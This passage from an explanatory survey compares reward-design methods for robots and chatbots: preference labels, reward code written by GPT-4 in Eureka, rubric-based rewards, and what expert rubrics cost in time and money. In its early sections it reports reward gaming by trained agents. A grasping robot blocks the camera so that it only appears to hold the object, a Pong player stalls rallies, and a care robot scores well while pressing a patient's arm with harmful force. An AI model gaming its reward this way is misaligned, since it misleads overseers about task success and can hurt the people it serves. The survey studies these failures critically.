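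Preference labels also have drawbacks. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, robots and game players exploited gaps in the learned reward. One player of the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. People therefore have to keep answering as training goes on. In another experiment, a robot meant to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold it. Each set of labels also teaches only one behaviour. The 900 answers about backflips are of no use for teaching the robot to run, whereas comparisons of door angle can be used for every angle a user might request.

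### Reward code from language models

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to do the trial and error. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes 16 candidate rewards. The system trains a robot with each one and measures how well it does the task. GPT-4 then receives the best candidate, with a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 revisions. Over five rounds in each of five independent runs, the system trains robots on up to 400 rewards for a single task.

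The resulting rewards matched or beat those written by experts on 24 of 29 simulated tasks. When the process started from the experts' own rewards, GPT-4 improved on them even when they were poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are worse at building a reward from them, because the first job is mostly common sense and the second takes experience with reinforcement learning. This supports the idea that choosing factors is easier, and it fits the failures in Booth and colleagues' study. But Ma and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis and didn't measure how long either job takes.

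People still had to supply the measure of success that the system used to pick the best reward, and a poor measure can give high scores to robots that move badly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such systems and tested 30 proposed improvements, of which only four clearly helped. On two tasks in which a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained robots scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward. Two of the researchers watched videos of the robots and judged the movement of all nine unnatural. A robot programmed to hop facing backwards scored about as well as those nine.

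The most worrying case was a simulated care robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. As with the door, a high score didn't mean the robot used sensible force. Experts had written these benchmark rewards, and a language model that optimises against them can only expose the gap between a high score and the intended behaviour. The human check had only two viewers, but that was enough to tell hopping backwards from walking.

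A team can test a reward against people's judgements before relying on it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a stakeholder's preferences. The result is only as reliable as the stakeholder's stated preferences.

Other developers avoid writing a reward for each task by training one model to judge many tasks. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* lists 114 such methods, which use general-purpose AI models to judge robots. These methods could remove most of the expert's work on each new task. However, none of the 27 systems in the paper's tests indicated when the camera had missed the decisive moment, so someone still has to check that the camera captures what the model needs to judge.

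### How a rubric becomes a reward

For open-ended text, no simulator can measure success, so developers often use a rubric. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, use a variation on the weighted sum. An AI judge marks each criterion as satisfied ($s_c = 1$) or not ($s_c = 0$), and the reward combines three kinds of criteria:

$$r = \text{avg}_{\text{required}}(s_c) + \alpha\,\text{avg}_{\text{bonus}}(s_c) - \beta\,\text{avg}_{\text{penalty}}(1-s_c).$$

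Required criteria can raise or lower the reward, bonus criteria can only raise it, and penalty criteria can only lower it. In the main experiment, every criterion was required, so an answer that satisfied 15 of 19 got a reward of 0.79.

Writing a reward also requires the expert to make repairs. After writing a criterion, the expert grades a sample answer by hand and checks that the AI judge agrees. The expert then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. In one case, a criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted the words "his heart" as alliteration, so the expert had to rewrite the criterion to define poetic alliteration.

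#### What clinicians' rubrics cost

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) measured how long rubrics take to write. The researchers studied Hyperscribe, a system that listens to medical appointments and updates the patient's record. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, most of them from real appointments. The researchers used the rubrics to evaluate the system and didn't train a model on them.

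For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes from different versions of the system, and picked the best and the worst. They then wrote a rubric of weighted criteria, usually about five. An AI judge scored both notes three times, and the researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest.

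The clinicians spent 919 hours over five months and produced 3,108 accepted rubrics. Each accepted rubric took 17.7 minutes on average, which costs about $29.50 at $100 an hour. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a rubric for every case at a total cost of about $14, or $0.02 each.

The clinicians' figure depends on which rubrics we count. They started 5,797 rubrics, but the study used only 1,646, two for each case. If we divide the 919 hours by the rubrics used, each took 33.5 minutes and cost about $56. Besides writing criteria, those hours cover reading the case, ranking the notes and reviewing scores. The model's $0.02 doesn't include any checking, because its rubrics didn't have to pass the test with the best and worst notes.

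To test whether the cheap rubrics give similar results, Shah and colleagues used each rubric to rank ten notes per case. They repeated this for seven versions of Hyperscribe and used Kendall's tau to measure agreement between rankings. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, a tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics put 71% of pairs in the same order.

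| Version of the system | Two clinicians' rubrics | Clinician's and model's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

For the last three versions, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as a second clinician's did. But about two thirds of the change came from clinicians agreeing less with each other. From version 5 on, the median note scored around 95%, up from 84%, and when nearly all the notes are good, any two rubrics will agree less on how to rank them.

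Shah and colleagues attribute the rest of the change to better model-written rubrics. This is hard to accept because o3 wrote only one rubric for each case, and the same rubrics were apparently used for all seven versions while the notes changed. Every rubric also had to include one criterion on completeness and one on avoiding repetition, which must have raised agreement among the rubrics.

The study therefore shows that a model can rank notes about as a clinician would when the notes are mostly good. For the earlier, weaker notes, the clinicians' rubrics agreed clearly better with each other than with the model's. The task also favoured the model, because the rubrics checked whether a note recorded the appointment accurately, not whether the doctor made good decisions. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, paid for the rubrics, and four of the nine researchers work for it.

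#### What expert rubrics buy in training

Mehta and colleagues trained a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B, on about 900 prompts with expert-written rubrics of 10 to 40 criteria each. The prompts were dense office tasks such as scheduling and business writing. After training, the chatbot passed 36.6% of tasks on AdvancedIF, a separate test of how well chatbots follow instructions, up from 28.2%. It also gained 10.1 percentage points on a test of longer conversations, although all the training prompts were single requests.

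These are substantial gains from a small dataset, but they come from one training run. The researchers also didn't train a chatbot on the same prompts with model-written rubrics, so we can't tell how much of the gain depended on the experts. Mehta and colleagues point to the 27-point gap between human and model-written rubrics in RubricBench, but that gap concerns judging answers, not training. All four researchers work for Surge AI, which sells human-made training data to AI developers and so has an interest in the result.

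They don't report how long the rubrics took. At the clinicians' rate of 17.7 minutes per rubric, 900 rubrics would take 266 hours and cost about $26,600. The real time and cost are probably higher, because these rubrics had a median of 19 criteria instead of five, a second expert reviewed each one, and the experts also wrote the prompts.

Some developers have the chatbot write its own criteria during training. In *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model proposes criteria that separate the good answers from the bad among its latest ones, and drops a criterion once every answer satisfies it. Across five tests in medicine, writing and science, a smaller model averaged 56.3 points and a larger one 61.1, beating the best comparable methods by 3.1 and 2.1 points. Those methods also used model-written rubrics, so the result shows that updating a rubric helps, but not that the updates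 can replace an expert.

### Expert minutes compared

A rubric is both a list of factors and a reward, even without weights. In Mehta and colleagues' experiment, the experts' unweighted list of criteria was the whole reward. This worked because a criterion determines which answer is better, while a factor is only a way in which answers differ. For example, length is a factor, and "stays under 200 words" is a criterion. To write that criterion, the expert has to notice that length matters and decide what the user wants. The clinicians' 17.7 minutes included both decisions and can't be divided between them.

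The time experts take to write rubrics is therefore more useful for comparing whole methods. An expert who writes a rubric doesn't need a separate factor list or reward, but usually has to write a new rubric for every prompt, whereas HelpSteer used the same four factors for its whole dataset.

The table gives the expert time for each product, without the time of crowd workers or computers.

| What the expert produces | Expert minutes | Basis |
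|---|---|---|
| Factor list for a robot task | Unknown | Not measured |
| Factor list for chatbot answers | Unknown | Not measured |
| Rubric for one clinical case | 17.7 | Measured, per accepted rubric |
| The same, counting only rubrics the study used | 33.5 | Calculated from the same hours |
| Rubric for one ComplexConstraints prompt | Unknown | Not reported |
| Review of a model-written rubric | Unknown | Not measured |
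| Coded reward for the grid game | 60 | Time limit; 53% of rewards failed |
| Coded reward for the backflip | 120 | Reported for a single reward |
| Coded reward for a real robot | Unknown | No figure in these studies |
| Success measure for a model that writes reward code | Unknown | Not measured |

No study here timed an expert choosing factors, so Lee and colleagues' expectation that this takes less work than writing a reward remains untested. As a rough comparison, writing the backflip reward took two hours. An expert who could list the factors for a similar task in ten minutes would save nearly all of that time. But the budget for the pushing task allowed four hours for choosing factors, wording questions and running a pilot.

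The answer also depends on whether the robot can measure the factors. In a simulator that reports the position of a block, an expert can, in minutes, write a reward for pushing the block to any goal, using the same squared distance as weakly-supervised control. With only a camera, the expert first needs software to find the block in a picture, and the crowd's comparisons train an encoder to do that. For simple goals like this one, the reward is easy to write, so weak labels mainly save the work of building a way to measure the factors.
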